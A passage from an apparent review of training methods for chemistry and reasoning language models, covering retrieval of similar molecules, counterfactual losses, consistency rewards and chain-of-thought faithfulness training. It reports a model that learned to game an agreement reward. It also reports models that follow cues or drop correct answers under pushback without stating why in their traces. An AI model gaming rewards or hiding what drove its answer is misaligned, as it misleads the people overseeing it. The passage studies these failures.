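In-context tuning trains a model on prompts that include molecules similar to the one in question, along with their known answers. At test time, a program again retrieves similar molecules with known answers and adds them to the prompt. These examples should help the model with unfamiliar molecules if similar molecules behave alike. *Large Language Models are In-Context Molecule Learners* (2024) describes an early version for translating between molecules and text.

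In their molecular perturbation study, Li and colleagues tested this remedy on edited versions of training molecules. They conclude that it can "partially expand" the range of edits over which a model stays reliable, so it reduced the losses without removing them. The test is fairly independent because the method doesn't reward correct answers about edited molecules, but it may also favour the method. The original molecule is only a few edits away from its variant, so it would be an obvious candidate for retrieval. If it were retrieved, the model could start from the original's answer and adjust it.

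*MolReJev* (Lu, Li and Bian, 2026) gives more detailed evidence of what retrieved molecules contribute, although not from a perturbation test. It trained Qwen3-4B to choose between labels, such as active and inactive, after reading the four most similar labelled molecules. The score was how often the model ranked a positive case above a negative one, where guessing gives 0.5. On eight groups of tasks left out of training, the tuned model averaged 0.565 without examples and 0.814 with them. The original Qwen3-4B went from 0.488 to 0.727, so most of the improvement came from the examples and a smaller part from the tuning.

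The choice of examples mattered a great deal. The scores below are for 157 drug-activity tests that were not used in training.

| Examples in the prompt | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.631 |
| Four least similar molecules | 0.616 |
| Four random molecules | 0.640 |
| Four most similar molecules | 0.760 |

Random examples were hardly better than none. A model that worked out from its examples what makes a compound active should benefit from random examples too, though four may be too few for that. The trained model seems to rely mainly on the labels of close relatives. It does somewhat more than copy them, because it usually beat a simple formula that predicts from the labels of the same four molecules. In one case, the prompt included an active relative that differed from the test compound by a single fluorine, and an inactive relative with a different side group. The model correctly favoured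 "inactive".

*Coder as Editor* (2025) separates training and test data more strictly. Its model was trained on artificial edits and learned to edit molecules by writing a short program instead of a new SMILES string. The researchers discarded every test case in which the old or new fragment had a similarity of 0.6 or more to any fragment used in training. The fine-tuned model carried out over 98% of the remaining edits correctly, while fine-tuning a model to write the edited string directly helped only marginally. So a narrowly trained model can handle edits unlike those it trained on, at least when software produces the edited string. However, carrying out a specified edit is much easier than predicting its chemical consequences.

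### Making the answer depend on the molecule

Some models give nearly the same answer whatever molecule they receive. Ye and colleagues built a penalty for this into the training of LatentChem, the model that reasons in vectors instead of words. LatentChem receives each molecule as a set of vectors from a separate encoder, and it could learn to disregard them and answer from the wording of the question. During training, the researchers therefore corrupt the molecule's vectors and compare how probable the correct answer is with and without the corruption. They use a hinge loss, which in its usual form is

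loss = max(0, *m* − [log *p*(answer | intact molecule) − log *p*(answer | corrupted molecule)])

A model that ignores the molecule assigns the same probability in both cases and gets the full penalty *m*. The penalty falls to zero once the gap reaches *m*. Coconut-Chem, a related model that also reasons in vectors, has the same kind of counterfactual objective.

This objective trains the model to make the old answer less likely when the vectors are corrupted, but not to give the right answer for a different molecule, which an answer-changing edit also tests. A corrupted set of vectors may not correspond to any real molecule, so the model could also learn to detect corruption. Even if the answer depends on the input, it may not depend on the reasoning in between. LatentChem was trained this way, yet its answers barely changed when Lu and colleagues swapped its reasoning vectors between molecules.

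In *LATENT-JEPA*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried to make those reasoning vectors more informative by adding two prediction tasks to Coconut-Chem's counterfactual objective. Small added networks use the last reasoning vector to predict a numerical summary of the rest of the written solution and another of the resulting molecule. These networks are used only during training.

The second task also had a shortcut. The summaries of different molecules were almost identical, with an average similarity of 0.989 (1 means that two vectors point the same way), so a network could do well by predicting what they all had in common. The researchers subtracted the average summary from each one, which reduced the similarity to 0.010 and left mainly the differences.

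With the added tasks, the model improved on all six properties it was asked to optimise. Its accuracy rose from 71.7% to 78.3% when adding a group to a molecule and from 76.7% to 86.7% when deleting one, but fell from 65.6% to 61.1% when substituting one for another. The addition and deletion percentages are consistent with a test of about 20 additions and 20 deletions, each attempted three times. If so, the gains are four and six more correct attempts out of 60, which could easily be due to chance.

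The benchmark scores are independent of the added training signal, but they measure ordinary performance, not robustness. Zhao and colleagues also tested whether a simple statistical model could recover the resulting molecule from the last vector. On examples kept out of training, it did so more accurately than before, and the similarity to the correct summary rose from 0.186 to 0.397. Those summaries came from the encoder used in training, but a second measure, based on a standard list of structural features that the training had not used, also showed closer agreement with the vectors. The vectors therefore contain more information about the particular molecule, which LatentChem's largely lacked. Another swap would be needed to find out whether the answers depend on that information.

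### Rewards that need no answer key

Lin and colleagues used their consistency test, which changes one fact and then undoes the change, to improve answers. The simplest method uses the test as a filter, so the model tries again if its first and third answers differ. Reaching agreement took about four attempts on average. The researchers also used agreement as a reward in reinforcement learning.

On versions of GSM8K with an irrelevant fact or an extra condition, both uses raised most models' accuracy, and the reward raised it slightly more. On altered computer programs, only the Llama models improved, and others got worse. On the ordinary GSM8K problems, there was little or no gain over adding worked examples to the prompt. The experiments covered mathematics and code, so any benefit for science is a guess.

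Accuracy is an independent measure when the reward is for agreement, but the models trained on the test questions themselves, without the answers. The worked examples in their prompts also showed the same kind of change as the test. When the researchers trained one small model for longer than usual, it restated the change in the third question instead of undoing it, and they found signs that it had learned only to make the first and last answers match.

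In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) aimed to improve a model's reasoning trace rather than its answer. They added a cue to a question, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B. A second model read the trace and predicted what the first model would answer without the cue. They trained the first model to imitate traces that led to correct predictions. When a trace led to a wrong prediction, the first model rewrote it to say that the cue had influenced the answer, and training made the original trace less likely.

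A model trained this way may follow the professor as often as before. The method wouldn't necessarily stop a model like Resonance-8B from abandoning correct answers under pushback, but the model should give the reason more openly in its trace.

Hase and Potts scored how well the simulator identified answers that a cue had changed. The score is the geometric mean of the share of influenced answers it detects and the share of uninfluenced answers it correctly identifies as uninfluenced. A simulator that detects 90% of influenced answers but correctly identifies only 40% of uninfluenced ones scores √(0.9 × 0.4) = 60%. Training raised this score by about 35 points for gpt-oss-120b, a large open-weight model. In a broader version, another model wrote varied what-if questions, for example by changing the substance or replacing "most" with "least", and the simulator's accuracy rose by only about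 two points. The questions came from tests of general knowledge, logic, ethics and law, not from science in particular.

The narrow kind of change produced a large gain and the varied kind a small one, as one would expect if the model had mostly learned to report cues. The researchers made the test more independent by holding six cues out of training. But every training cue pushed the model towards an answer, and the improvement did not carry over to cues that counted against an answer.
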